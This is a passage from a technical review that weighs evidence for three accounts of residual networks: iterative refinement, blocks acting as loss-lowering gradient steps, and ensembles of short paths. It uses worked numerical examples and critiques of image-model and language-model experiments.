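A unit can get closer to its final value with each block even if no block refines an estimate. Suppose a stage has six blocks, like the third stage of the 50-layer ResNet, and each block just adds an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the unit. After the first block, five updates remain. The variances of independent numbers add, so the difference between the unit's current and final values has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. After the second block, four updates remain and the standard deviation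 is 2. It continues to fall with each block, reaching 0 after the sixth.

| After block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

This random walk shows both signs that Greff and colleagues took as evidence of refinement. It would also pass a more demanding test of whether each update points toward A. The second block's update is one of the five that make up the remaining distance, so its correlation with that distance is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Trained blocks are not adding random numbers, since the network classifies images well, but a measurement that gives the same result for a random walk cannot show that the blocks are refining an estimate.

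### What single channels respond to

One can check more directly whether a channel responds to the same thing before and after a block. For this, Greff and colleagues rely on *Visualizing Residual Networks* (Chu, Yang and Tadinada, 2017), a student course project at Berkeley. For individual channels of a 50-layer ResNet, the students found the nine image patches that produced the strongest response after each block of a stage.

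Greff and colleagues reprint an example in which a channel's top nine patches show three light sources and six shiny reflections after the first block, and eight reflections in later blocks. Chu and colleagues show what appears to be the same channel with the caption "Not randomly chosen." They also picked a channel in which the number of tandem bicycles among the top nine patches rose from one to six to nine over three blocks.

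The randomly selected channels are better evidence, and most of them fit the theory. After the first block of the last stage, seven of the nine patches for one channel showed men in suits, and by the end all nine did. Another channel hardly changed. In the first stage, a channel that responded to slightly curved lines came to respond more to loops and tighter curves. But channel 210 responded to nothing recognizable after the first block and to parallel lines after the second, which looks more like a new feature in an empty channel than a better estimate of an old one.

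Chu and colleagues also briefly examined AlexNet, which has no skip connections. Few of its units shared more than one top patch with a unit in the next layer, and clear examples of refinement were rare. They also found no obvious correspondence between channels with the same number in consecutive stages of the ResNet. A feature usually had several partial matches in the next stage, which then diverged. This agrees with the claim that the level of representation changes between stages.

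*Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) measures how much a channel keeps its old feature after a block's update. ResNet18 is a small residual network with two blocks in each of its four stages. For each channel, Longon generated one image that strongly excited the channel in the skipped input and another that strongly excited it in the block's update. Longon then showed the network both images and divided the channel's output for the first by its output for the second. If the outputs are 6 and 2, the ratio is 3, so the channel has mostly kept its old feature. A ratio near 1 means that the channel responds to both features, and a ratio near 0 means that the new feature has replaced the old one.

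In the blocks that change the dimensions, most channels had low ratios, as Greff and colleagues would predict. Blocks within a stage had a mixture of kept, combined and replaced features, except for the last block of the network, where every channel had a ratio below 0.25. That block seems to have replaced all its features, although under the theory it should have refined them. The change may be smaller than the ratios suggest, because the old and new features in this block often looked alike.

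The behavior of some channels is hard to classify. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) found channels whose input responds to a small version of a pattern, such as a slanted cylinder, and whose update responds to a larger version. After the addition, the channel responds to both. About 18 percent of the channels met the criteria for this in the second block of both the second and third stages. Fixing these channels at their average values reduced accuracy on enlarged images more than fixing random channels did. The evidence is tentative because the difference was small and the criteria for finding the channels relied on generated images.

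If the feature is "small cylinder", the block has changed it into something broader, but if the feature is "cylinder of any size", the block has improved an estimate that used to miss the large ones. The theory defines A as the value that the unit converges to, so almost any change within a stage can be described as refinement after the fact. The theory makes a testable prediction only if someone specifies the feature independently of the last block.

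### Continuing past the last block

Another way to avoid relying on the last block's output is to repeat the correction after that block. The estimate should then stay the same if it has converged and keep changing if it has not. In *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) ran this test on image networks.

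An iterative method can solve an inverse problem by repeatedly correcting a guess. For example, to find z when 1.5z = 3, you can start with a guess of 3 and at each step subtract 0.3 times the error, 1.5 × guess − 3. The guesses are 3, 2.55, 2.30, 2.17 and so on, approaching 2. The corrections get smaller as the error shrinks, and would be zero at 2.

Lippl and colleagues trained small ResNets on a two-number version of this problem. The networks approached the answer smoothly, and dropping one block made little difference. But when the researchers applied the last block again, the estimate went past the answer and kept moving at about the same speed. This happened even in a network whose blocks all had the same weights.

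Lippl and colleagues then trained six copies of a larger ResNet on CIFAR-10, each with three stages of 16 blocks. To see how an estimate developed, they took the hidden state after each block and passed it directly to the next stage. The classification error fell smoothly as they used later blocks, which suggests that the blocks in a stage share a common format. They also applied the last block of each stage up to 16 more times. No stage was particularly robust to this, although the first was the most robust. They suggest describing these networks as "a sequence of operations smoothly approaching their final estimate" instead of as iterative refinement.

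Training used a fixed number of blocks, so it may not have encouraged the networks to converge. Lippl and colleagues therefore trained versions that limited how much a block's update could change when its input changed. These networks did stay close to their final estimates, but nearly all of them made more errors on CIFAR-10 than the unrestricted ones. Being able to move away from an estimate seems to help ordinary ResNets on this task.

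The test is strict because the last block never received its own output as input during training. Greff and colleagues don't claim that one block could be repeated forever. In their account, each block may correct the errors that earlier blocks leave behind, so applying the last block again may not improve the estimate. The result therefore counts against the idea that a stage of an ordinary ResNet acts like a convergent loop, but it leaves open whether the blocks in a stage estimate the same features.

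Testing whether blocks refine estimates of the same features would require a target from outside the network. For fur, it could be a set of images that people have labeled for fur. If the blocks refine an estimate of fur, the value of the unit that represents fur should get closer to each image's label from one block to the next, and the unit should not come to track something else. Few features inside a network have such labels, but every training image has a correct class, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from it. Jastrzębski and colleagues used the loss to define refinement and found that early blocks often change the representation substantially while later ones mostly refine it.

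## The view that each block takes a step that lowers the loss

The gradient-step view is easier to test than feature identity because testing it does not require working out what any unit represents. Anyone with a trained network and some labeled images can check whether each block's update points in a direction that lowers the loss.

### From the loss to the direction of an update

Jastrzębski and colleagues begin by treating every hidden state as if it were the last one. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results from feeding h directly into the network's final classifier. For the last hidden state, $h_L$, this is the network's actual loss. The last block produces $h_L$ by adding an update to $h_{L-1}$, so if the update is small,

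$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1}) + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1})}{\partial h_{L-1}}$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The formula is a first-order approximation, which means it assumes that the slope of the loss stays the same along the whole update. Applying it to the block before, and so on back to block i, gives

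$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Training lowers the left side, which it can do by making the terms of the sum negative. A term is negative when the update and the gradient point in broadly opposite directions. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that residual connections encourage each block to move the hidden state in a direction that lowers the loss.

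Suppose the hidden state is a single number h, currently 0, and the loss is ½(h − 1)². The slope is h − 1 = −1, so the formula predicts that an update of 0.2 will change the loss by 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. The loss actually falls from 0.5 to 0.32, a change of −0.18. The approximation gets worse as the update grows. For an update of 3, the formula predicts a change of −3, but the update overshoots the target so far that the loss rises by 1.5. A negative inner product therefore guarantees a lower loss only if the update is small.

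The derivation also applies only to the sum, so individual terms can have either sign. Two blocks that contribute +1 and −3 lower the loss as much as two that contribute −1 each. Jastrzębski and colleagues compare residual networks to gradient boosting, which builds a predictor as a sum of small models and fits each new one to the direction that lowers the loss of the sum so far. But boosting trains its models one at a time, so each has to help as soon as it is added. Residual blocks train together on the final loss, so an early block can make the immediate prediction worse if later blocks make up for it.

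### A gradient step without the answer

A block cannot literally follow the gradient, because the gradient depends on the correct answer, which the network does not receive. Suppose the final classifier, applied to some intermediate hidden state, gives "dog" a probability of 70 percent, and 70 percent of the images with that hidden state are dogs. The slope of the loss with respect to the "dog" score is the predicted probability minus 1 if the image is a dog, and the predicted probability otherwise. The slope is therefore −0.3 for 70 percent of the images and +0.7 for the other 30 percent, which averages to zero, so raising or lowering the score for all of them would not reduce their average loss.

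A block can improve on a well-calibrated prediction only by separating cases for which the classifier still gives the same prediction. The information needed to separate them may already be elsewhere in the hidden state. In a transformer, attention may also bring it in from other tokens.

Layers can perform true gradient descent when the input contains everything needed to compute the gradient. *Provable optimal transport with transformers* (2024) proves that some transformer weights do this for optimal transport, the problem of moving one set of points onto another at the lowest total cost. The attention layers store the successive estimates in part of an enlarged prompt. The paper presents this as support for Jastrzębski and colleagues' hypothesis. However, it shows only that such weights exist, and the quantity being minimized comes from the problem in the prompt. Experiments are needed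 to determine whether ordinary training produces blocks that lower the training loss.

### Cosines in four image networks

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four kinds of residual network on CIFAR-10 and measured the cosine between each block's update and the gradient of the loss. The cosine is −1 when the update points directly down the gradient and 0 when the update is perpendicular to it.

The average cosine was negative for every block in all four networks, and most negative in the later blocks. Results on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, led to the same conclusions. In the last block of the 110-layer ResNet, the cosine was around −0.1. An update with that cosine is far from a pure gradient step, since only about one percent of its squared length lies along the gradient. The rest either leaves the immediate loss unchanged to first order or does something the cosine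 does not measure.

The four networks differed in how much the first blocks changed the hidden state. To measure this, Jastrzębski and colleagues divided the length of each update by the length of the block's input. They also deleted single blocks from the trained networks.

| Network | Residual blocks | Learned projections between stages | Size of the first updates | Effect of deleting an early block |
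|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 54, in three stages | Two | Moderate | No drastic loss of accuracy |
| Wide ResNet | 12, in three stages | Two | Moderate | No drastic loss of accuracy |
| Single-representation ResNet | 10, in one stage | None | Up to twice the input | Severe, especially for the first block |
| Average-pooling ResNet | 30, in three stages | None | Up to twice the input | Severe, especially for the first block |

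In the two networks without learned projections, the first block could more or less overwrite its input, and the network could not work without that block. Later blocks made much smaller updates, and deleting most of them had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues infer that every network needs some layers that build a new representation. Where learned projections between stages can do this, the blocks mostly refine the representation, but otherwise the first blocks have to build it.

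This fits Greff and colleagues' proposal that the level of representation changes between stages, but the average-pooling network fits it less well. That network has three stages separated only by averaging, and its large updates were concentrated at the start of the first stage. If each stage needed a new level of features, we would expect large updates at the start of the second and third stages too.

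Small updates do not have to be refinements. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that learning a new representation requires a large change, but a block can add a new feature by writing a short vector in an unused direction, and later blocks can amplify it.

They also looked at which images the last five blocks of ResNet-110 affected. They called an image borderline if a change of less than 10 percent in probability would switch the prediction between right and wrong. The next block corrected a considerable share of these images, while accuracy on the whole dataset barely moved. This is expected, because small updates can only change the predicted class of images near the boundary. It is more informative that the corrections outnumbered the new mistakes. Even so, test loss rose after the last block, while training loss kept falling.

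Jastrzębski and colleagues also attached the final classifier after each block of the last stage and found that accuracy increased very gradually from block to block. This fits their conclusion that early blocks build a representation and later blocks mostly refine it.

### The gradient from the classifier and the gradient from later layers

The meaning of a negative cosine depends on how the researchers computed the gradient. The derivation uses the readout gradient, which comes from applying the final classifier directly to an intermediate hidden state. In ResNet-110, this works only in the last stage, because the classifier takes 64 channels, while hidden states have 16 in the first stage and 32 in the second. For one set of cosines, reported in an appendix, Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the classifier to each hidden state, so they measured only the last stage. Their main results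 include blocks in every stage, so the cosines for the early stages must use the backpropagated gradient, which passes through all the later layers.

The two gradients can differ on whether the same block's step lowers the loss. For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, a and b, both starting at 0. Block 1 sets b to 1, and block 2 adds b to a. The classifier uses only a, the target is 2, and the loss is ½(a − 2)². The network's final answer is a = 1, with a loss of 0.5. Without block 1, b stays at 0, so the final answer is a = 0 and the loss is 2.

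| Block | Update to (a, b) | Readout gradient | Cosine | Backpropagated gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | −0.71 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −0.71 |

Block 1 produces an intermediate result, b, that block 2 needs, which is the simplest form of composition. Block 1's step has a cosine of 0 with the readout gradient, because changing b does not affect a classifier that reads only a. The backpropagated gradient takes block 2 into account, so b matters, and block 1 has the same cosine as block 2. A negative cosine with the backpropagated gradient is therefore not evidence against composition.

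Roughly, such a cosine means that slightly enlarging the block's update would lower the final loss. Training can already enlarge an update by scaling up the block's weights, so a well-trained network should have little left to gain this way. If the target in the example were 1, the answer would be exactly right and the backpropagated gradient would be zero, even though both blocks would perform the same computation as before. The cosine with this gradient therefore reflects the remaining errors more than the kind of computation a block performs.

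The best evidence for the gradient-step view in image networks is thus the cosines from the last stage, where Jastrzębski and colleagues used the readout gradient. These were consistently negative in all four networks. The single-representation network has only one stage, so the result covers all ten of its blocks, including the first, which changed the hidden state drastically. That block's update pointed down the slope of the readout loss, even though the block apparently built a new representation instead of refining an old one.

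### The same measurement in a language model

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the cosine experiment on Pythia 6.9B, an open 32-layer language model, using about 16 million tokens of text that the model had not seen in training. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95 percent of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05.

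Even a cosine of −0.05 is notable between vectors with very many entries, because random vectors of that size are almost exactly perpendicular. Belrose and colleagues combined the hidden states of a whole sequence into one vector with 8,388,608 entries. They then drew 250 random vectors of the same size and compared them in pairs. Only 5 percent of those cosines were below −0.0006, whereas virtually all of the cosines in Pythia were.

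This baseline favors the hypothesis because it assumes that real updates and gradients spread evenly over all 8 million dimensions. Belrose and colleagues point out that a few directions account for much of the variation in transformer hidden states. If the vectors effectively varied along only 10,000 dimensions, chance alone would put 5 percent of cosines below about −0.016. The consistent sign is harder to attribute to chance, because unrelated vectors should have positive cosines as often as negative ones.

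The paper does not specify which gradient the measurement used. Its derivation defines the loss as a loss function applied to the final linear classifier's output, which implies the readout gradient. But the paper describes the measured gradient only by its dimension, which is the same for both gradients in a transformer because every hidden state has the same width.

The meaning of this result depends on which gradient Belrose and colleagues used. If they used the readout gradient, nearly every layer of Pythia slightly improves the prediction that the classifier could make at that point. This would agree with their finding that predictions from a trained lens get better from layer to layer. If they used the backpropagated gradient, the result would be just as likely in a model where early layers only prepare inputs for later ones. Repeating the measurement with both gradients would resolve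 this, because a layer that mostly composes should have a clearly negative cosine with the backpropagated gradient and a cosine near zero with the readout gradient.

In either case, the update is not much like a gradient step, because at a cosine of −0.05 only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. Some of the rest may store information for later layers or tokens.

The derivation also requires small updates, and transformers seem to meet this condition after the first layer. *Deja Vu* (2023) examined Meta's OPT language models and found that the input to each attention or MLP sublayer was much longer than the vector the sublayer added to it, except in the first layer, where the added vector was larger. In later layers, the addition barely changed the hidden state's direction (the cosine between the states before and after was close to 1), and the added vector was nearly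 perpendicular to the input.

These ratios are not enough to infer refinement, because the residual stream is a running sum and usually gets longer as layers add to it. After 49 mutually perpendicular updates of length 1, the stream has length 7. Another update of length 1 is then only a seventh as long as its input, even if every layer has written an entirely new feature.

### Applying a trained block again

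A block that has learned to correct errors should be able to correct them more than once. Jastrzębski and colleagues say that repeatedly applying the same function is "a fundamental requirement" for a truly iterative procedure. They took a trained ResNet-110 and applied its last block 20 more times. The hidden state grew out of control, so they scaled down the block's output. The cosine then stayed negative at all 20 extra steps, compared with only two without the scaling.

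The rescaled network's accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 percent, but there were only 51 of these images on average, so the gain amounts to about five of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The loss on training images fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, while the loss on test images went up. Lippl and colleagues repeated blocks without rescaling them and found that the estimate moved past the answer. The two results are compatible because scaling down the extra steps limits how far they can overshoot.

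In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing with a language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, without changing its weights. They ran a range of layers three times in a row before continuing to the rest. They tried every combination of first and last layer on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Every combination lowered accuracy, and some brought it close to chance.

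Accuracy recovered when Lys and colleagues averaged the hidden state after each repetition with the earlier ones, including the one from a normal pass. The 2B model then scored 69.5 percent instead of 68.8 on WinoGrande, and 26.0 percent instead of 25.0 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The 9B version of Gemma gained less than half a point on every test, and Llama 3 8B improved on some tests and got worse on others. Nearly all of these differences are within the stated error of about one point or more. They had also used WinoGrande to choose which layers to repeat, so the gain there is probably overstated. Still, random noise of the same size mostly left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, which suggests that the repeated layers do more than just disturb the hidden state.

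Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* that plain repetition does damage because the later layers learned to work with a hidden state that has received the update once. Repeating the layers moves the hidden state twice as far, to values the later layers have rarely received. They therefore replace the full step with two half-steps. They add half the update, recompute the update from the new hidden state, and add half of the result.

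The largest gain they report is 2.64 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Results depend heavily on the choice of layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, looping the four middle layers raised the average score on 16 tasks by 0.55 points, but looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.73.

This success is weaker evidence for refinement than it appears, because half-steps also work for a block that doesn't correct its input. For example, a block could add 1 to every input, whereas a correcting block with a target of 1 would add the difference between the target and its input.

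| Block | Update | After one pass from h = 0 | After two full passes | After two half-steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | 1 − h | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Adding | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Repeating the correcting block does no harm, because its second update is zero. The adding block overshoots on the second full pass but reaches the correct result after two half-steps. Frozen language models still work acceptably with half-steps but do badly with full repetition, so on this test they look more like the adding block. As in the test by Lippl and colleagues, a real correcting block might fail only because it never trained on its own output, but even then the experiment would not support the gradient-step view.

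The gains may also be smaller than the best cases suggest. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added a training-free loop to Qwen3-8B, which raised the number of layer passes per token from 36 to 45. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.4 percent on GSM8K, just short of statistical significance, and from 76.0 to 76.6 percent on the harder MATH-500, a difference that chance could easily explain.

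### Training one block to do the work of several

If a network applies the same block repeatedly during training, the block has to learn to work on its own output. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-110 in which all blocks from the fifth onward in each stage shared weights. This cut the number of parameters to about a third, roughly as many as in an ordinary 38-layer ResNet.

At first it did worse than the 38-layer network on new images, even though both fit the training images about equally well. Repeating the same operation had made the hidden states and gradients explode at the start of training. Jastrzębski and colleagues fixed this by giving each repetition its own batch normalization, as Liao and Poggio had done, and its own learned scales, which they started at 0.1.

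| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, separate weights | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared weights | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 146 layers, shared weights | 0.58 million | 6.82% | 29.49% |
| 182 layers, shared weights | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, separate weights | 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

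On CIFAR-10, repetition recovered a little under half of the difference between the 38-layer and 110-layer networks, but adding more repetitions erased the gain. On CIFAR-100, the shared 110-layer network did slightly worse than the 38-layer one, and even 182 layers recovered only a small part of the difference. If the later blocks of an ordinary ResNet-110 all performed the same correction, sharing their weights should have hurt performance very little. It hurt performance more on the task with more classes, so the separate weights must contribute something that repetition does not replace.

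Loops learned late in a language model's training show a similar limit. Sukthanker and Cameron fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models with a loop and trained a copy of each on the same data without one. The loop raised the smallest model's average on GSM8K and MATH-500 from 44.2 to 48.3 percent. Part of this 0.8B model's gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have run past the length limit, but the looped model still scored higher when a rule forced both versions to finish. The 4B and 9B models gained nothing. A lack of room to improve does not explain this, since the unlooped 9B model scored 6 to 13 points higher than the unlooped 4B model on harder tests.

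Training a pretrained model to predict well after repeating its middle layers can also make its ordinary single pass worse, as Shen, Zhao and Li (2026) found in *One Model, Two Paths*. Training on both outputs together greatly reduced this harm. The harm would be hard to explain if the middle layers of a pretrained model already performed a repeatable correction. Loops work much better when a model learns them from the beginning. Sukthanker and Cameron cite models pretrained with loops on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, and these do become more accurate with extra repetitions.

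The results most favorable to this view come from transformers that classify rows of tables. Balef and colleagues repeated single layers in six such trained models, and accuracy improved slightly for some layers in two of them. They then trained three small models from scratch: one with six separate layers, one with a single layer applied once, and one with a single layer applied up to six times. The model that applied its layer once did clearly worse than the others, but the looped model performed almost identically to the six-layer model with 20 percent of the parameters.

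Balef and colleagues take this as evidence that depth in these models mainly provides more rounds of the same kind of computation. The comparison is fair because the looped model and the six-layer model do the same amount of computation per prediction. However, the test was small, and both models performed well below the best ones available. It also shows that one repeated layer can match six separate layers, but those six might reach the same accuracy by each doing a different part of the computation. In the larger trained models, swapping two layers generally reduced accuracy, so those layers were not interchangeable.

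## The view that a residual network is an ensemble of short paths

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging them, so removing one model out of twenty barely changes the result. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argued that a residual network behaves similarly because its blocks form a huge number of short, overlapping paths, and the output changes little when many of them are lost. This would explain why deleting a block from a trained ResNet does so little damage, which is one of the main facts that iterative estimation is also meant to explain.

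### Counting the paths

Take a network with three residual blocks and the input $y_0$. Substituting each block's output into the next gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + F_1(y_0) + F_2\big(y_0 + F_1(y_0)\big) + F_3\big(y_0 + F_1(y_0) + F_2(y_0 + F_1(y_0))\big)$$

At each block, a signal can go through the learned function or around it along the skip connection. Three blocks therefore give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths: one around all the blocks, three through a single block, three through two blocks, and one through all three. A residual network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, whereas a plain network has only one. The 54 blocks of a 110-layer ResNet give about 18 quadrillion paths.

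### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 normally and then deleted one block at a time, leaving the skip connection in place. They did the same with a 15-layer VGG network, using 128 channels in every layer so that they could remove any layer. Deleting any VGG layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the ResNet, only deleting a block that changes the dimensions had a noticeable effect, and that effect was modest. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet behaved similarly, although its dimension-changing blocks mattered more.

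Deleting a layer harms VGG more than a ResNet because VGG loses its only path, while the ResNet keeps the half of its paths that go around the deleted block. When Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks at random, the ResNet's error rose smoothly, to around 20 percent after ten deletions. It also rose smoothly when they swapped random pairs of blocks with matching dimensions. They regard this as typical of ensembles, whose performance changes gradually with the number of members.

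However, the number of paths cannot explain the size of the damage. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, about one in a thousand. (The paper gives one in a million, but 2¹⁰ is 1,024.) Averaging 2⁴⁴ paths would remove independent errors almost as completely as averaging 2⁵⁴, and averaging any number of paths would not remove errors they all share. Yet the deletions more than tripled the error, from about 6 percent. The damage must depend on which paths disappear, or on what happens to the blocks that remain.

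### Short paths carry most of the gradient

Most paths go through about half the blocks. In the 54-block network, the average length is 27 blocks, and more than 95 percent of paths go through 19 to 35. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) still uses a measure of this kind. It gives ResNet-34 an effective depth of 18, which equals the two layers at the ends plus half of the 32 layers inside its blocks.

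Veit and colleagues found that the paths that matter for training are much shorter than average. They ran images forward through a trained network and sent the gradient back along one path at a time. For a path of length k, they picked k blocks at random, passed the gradient through the learned functions of those blocks, and used the skip connection everywhere else. The gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with k.

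To see how this favors short paths, suppose each learned function reduces the gradient to a quarter of its size.

| Blocks on the path | Number of paths | Gradient along each path | Total for this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 0.25 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 0.00098 | 3,090 |
| 11 | 96 billion | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 22,800 |
| 17 | 47 trillion | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2,750 |
| 27 | 1.9 quadrillion | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.11 |

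Very short paths are too rare to contribute much, and paths of average length carry almost no gradient. In this example, paths of 5 to 17 blocks supply 97.5 percent of the total gradient. Veit and colleagues found the same range in the real network, where these paths supplied almost all the gradient but made up only 0.45 percent of paths. Their calculation adds the sizes of the gradients and ignores their directions, so it does not account for gradients that cancel.

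They then trained a network from scratch using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, which gives an average path length of 11.5. Its test error was 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that training does not need the long paths.

This conclusion is hard to draw from the experiment, because dropping blocks at random can improve a network by itself. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) had introduced the technique a few months earlier. In that version, the probability of keeping a block falls steadily from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, so about 40 of the 54 blocks are active on average. After training, the network uses every block but multiplies each update by the probability of keeping that block. The technique reduced the error on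 CIFAR-10 from 6.41 to 5.25 percent but did not help on ImageNet. The network that Veit and colleagues retrained could therefore have lost some accuracy from missing long paths and regained it from the random dropping. Its 23 active blocks also ran one after another, so a block could still build on the output of many others.

Path lengths also offer an explanation for the damage from multiple deletions. If a network has n blocks and d of them are gone, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is

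$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

For x = 5, n = 54 and d = 10, this is (44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40)/(54 × 53 × 52 × 51 × 50), or 34 percent.

| Blocks deleted | Surviving paths of length 5 | Of length 10 | Of length 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 81% | 69% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.005% |

Short paths survive far more often than long ones. Veit and colleagues point out that this agrees with the results, since the network performed fairly well after ten deletions but badly after twenty. But this explanation assumes that a surviving path still contributes what it did before, which is true only for a special kind of network.

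### The output does not split into separate paths

The assumption holds if every block is linear. Let $F_i(x) = a_i x$, where $a_i$ is a fixed number. Then

$$y_3 = (1+a_1)(1+a_2)(1+a_3)\,y_0$$

$$= (1 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_1a_2 + a_1a_3 + a_2a_3 + a_1a_2a_3)\,y_0$$

Each of the eight terms belongs to one path. Deleting block 2 sets $a_2$ to zero, which removes four terms and leaves the other four unchanged.

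Real blocks are nonlinear, so their outputs can't always be split into separate paths. For example, suppose the input is 1, block 1 adds twice its input, and block 2 adds max(0, x − 2), where x is its input. Block 1 adds 2, so block 2 receives 3 and adds 1, which makes the output 4. If the paths were separate, block 2 would process the original 1 and block 1's contribution of 2 independently. It would add zero for both, and the output would be 3. Block 2 adds 1 only because it receives both numbers together, so that 1 doesn't belong to any single path.

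Wu, Shen and van den Hengel made this objection in *Wider or Deeper* (2016), soon after the original paper appeared. The output of a nonlinear network with n blocks splits only into the input plus one update per block, which makes n + 1 terms. For 54 blocks that is 55 terms, not 18 quadrillion. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024), Chen, Xu and colleagues showed how to split nonlinear networks into 2ⁿ approximate paths, but the split leaves a remainder that generally does not vanish, however many terms they use for each path.

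The gradient does split into 2ⁿ terms, even in a nonlinear network. By the chain rule, the slope of the three-block output is

$$\frac{dy_3}{dy_0} = (1 + F_3')(1 + F_2')(1 + F_1')$$

which multiplies out into eight terms just as the linear network did. The measurements of gradient along individual paths are therefore legitimate, but they describe small changes around one hidden state. Deleting block 1 changes the input of block 2, and so changes $F_2'$ as well. Even the gradient along a path that avoids block 1 can be different afterwards.

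The argument about gradients also applies to networks without skip connections. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) rewrites each layer of a plain network as its initial function plus the change made by training. If these changes are small, products of many of them are negligible, and the network is "effectively shallow" in the same sense. Short effective paths therefore cannot explain on their own why a ResNet still works after losing a block but VGG fails after losing a layer.

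Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, defend the ensemble view with a different expansion. They multiply every update by a small number λ and write the output of n blocks as a series:

$$z + \lambda \sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + \dots$$

In the first sum, every block works directly on the original input z, so this sum resembles an ensemble of n shallow models. Dherin and Munn call the second sum an ensemble of more complex models, but it also measures how much the update from an earlier block i changes the update from a later block j. Setting λ to 1/n would keep each sum roughly constant in size as the network gets deeper, so adding blocks would not make this dependence between blocks negligible. But networks with this setting were less accurate on test images, so Dherin and Munn recommend tuning λ around 1/√n, a larger value that gives the second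 sum even more weight relative to the first.

### Members that share their weights

Models in an ordinary ensemble train separately, so they tend to make different mistakes. In a residual network, two paths share the weights of every block they have in common, and all the paths train together on a single loss. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are "not strict ensembles". Greff and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Veit paper, which called residual networks "exponential ensembles" in its title. The final title was changed to claim only that they behave like ensembles.

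Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, accept the comparison but find it incomplete, because it does not explain why deep ResNets are more accurate than real ensembles of standard networks. They suggest that the balance between short and long paths changes during training. In their simplified model, each layer on a path multiplies the path's contribution by β, and the most influential paths go through a fraction β/(1 + β) of the layers. This fraction is one fifth when β = 0.25 and two thirds when β = 2. They argue that β starts small and grows as batch normalization's learned scales increase, so the network begins as a shallow ensemble and becomes deeper. However, the model relies on independence assumptions that real networks violate, and Veit and colleagues still found mostly short paths when they measured a network that had finished training.

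Stochastic depth is a more literal case of ensemble training, since every batch trains a different subset of the blocks. Huang and colleagues describe it as training 2ⁿ networks with shared weights. If ordinary training left blocks heavily dependent on each other, stochastic depth should make the network much more robust to deleting blocks. Veit and colleagues found only a slight improvement, mainly in the dimension-changing blocks. But they deleted one block at a time, which does little harm even to an ordinary ResNet. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained this way do become resilient to skipping layers after deployment.

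### More paths without more depth

If a residual network is an ensemble, adding members should help even if the network gets no deeper. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested this by putting k learned functions side by side in each block:

$$y = x + F^1(x) + F^2(x) + \dots + F^k(x)$$

They count 2ᵏ possibilities for each block, because a signal can use or skip each of its k functions, and so 2ᵏⁿ paths through n blocks. But functions in the same block do not process each other's output. If a path can use at most one function per block, there are only (k + 1)ⁿ paths. The networks in the table have about 1.7 million parameters each.

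| Network | Blocks | Paths as Abdi and Nahavandi count them | Paths with at most one function per block | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
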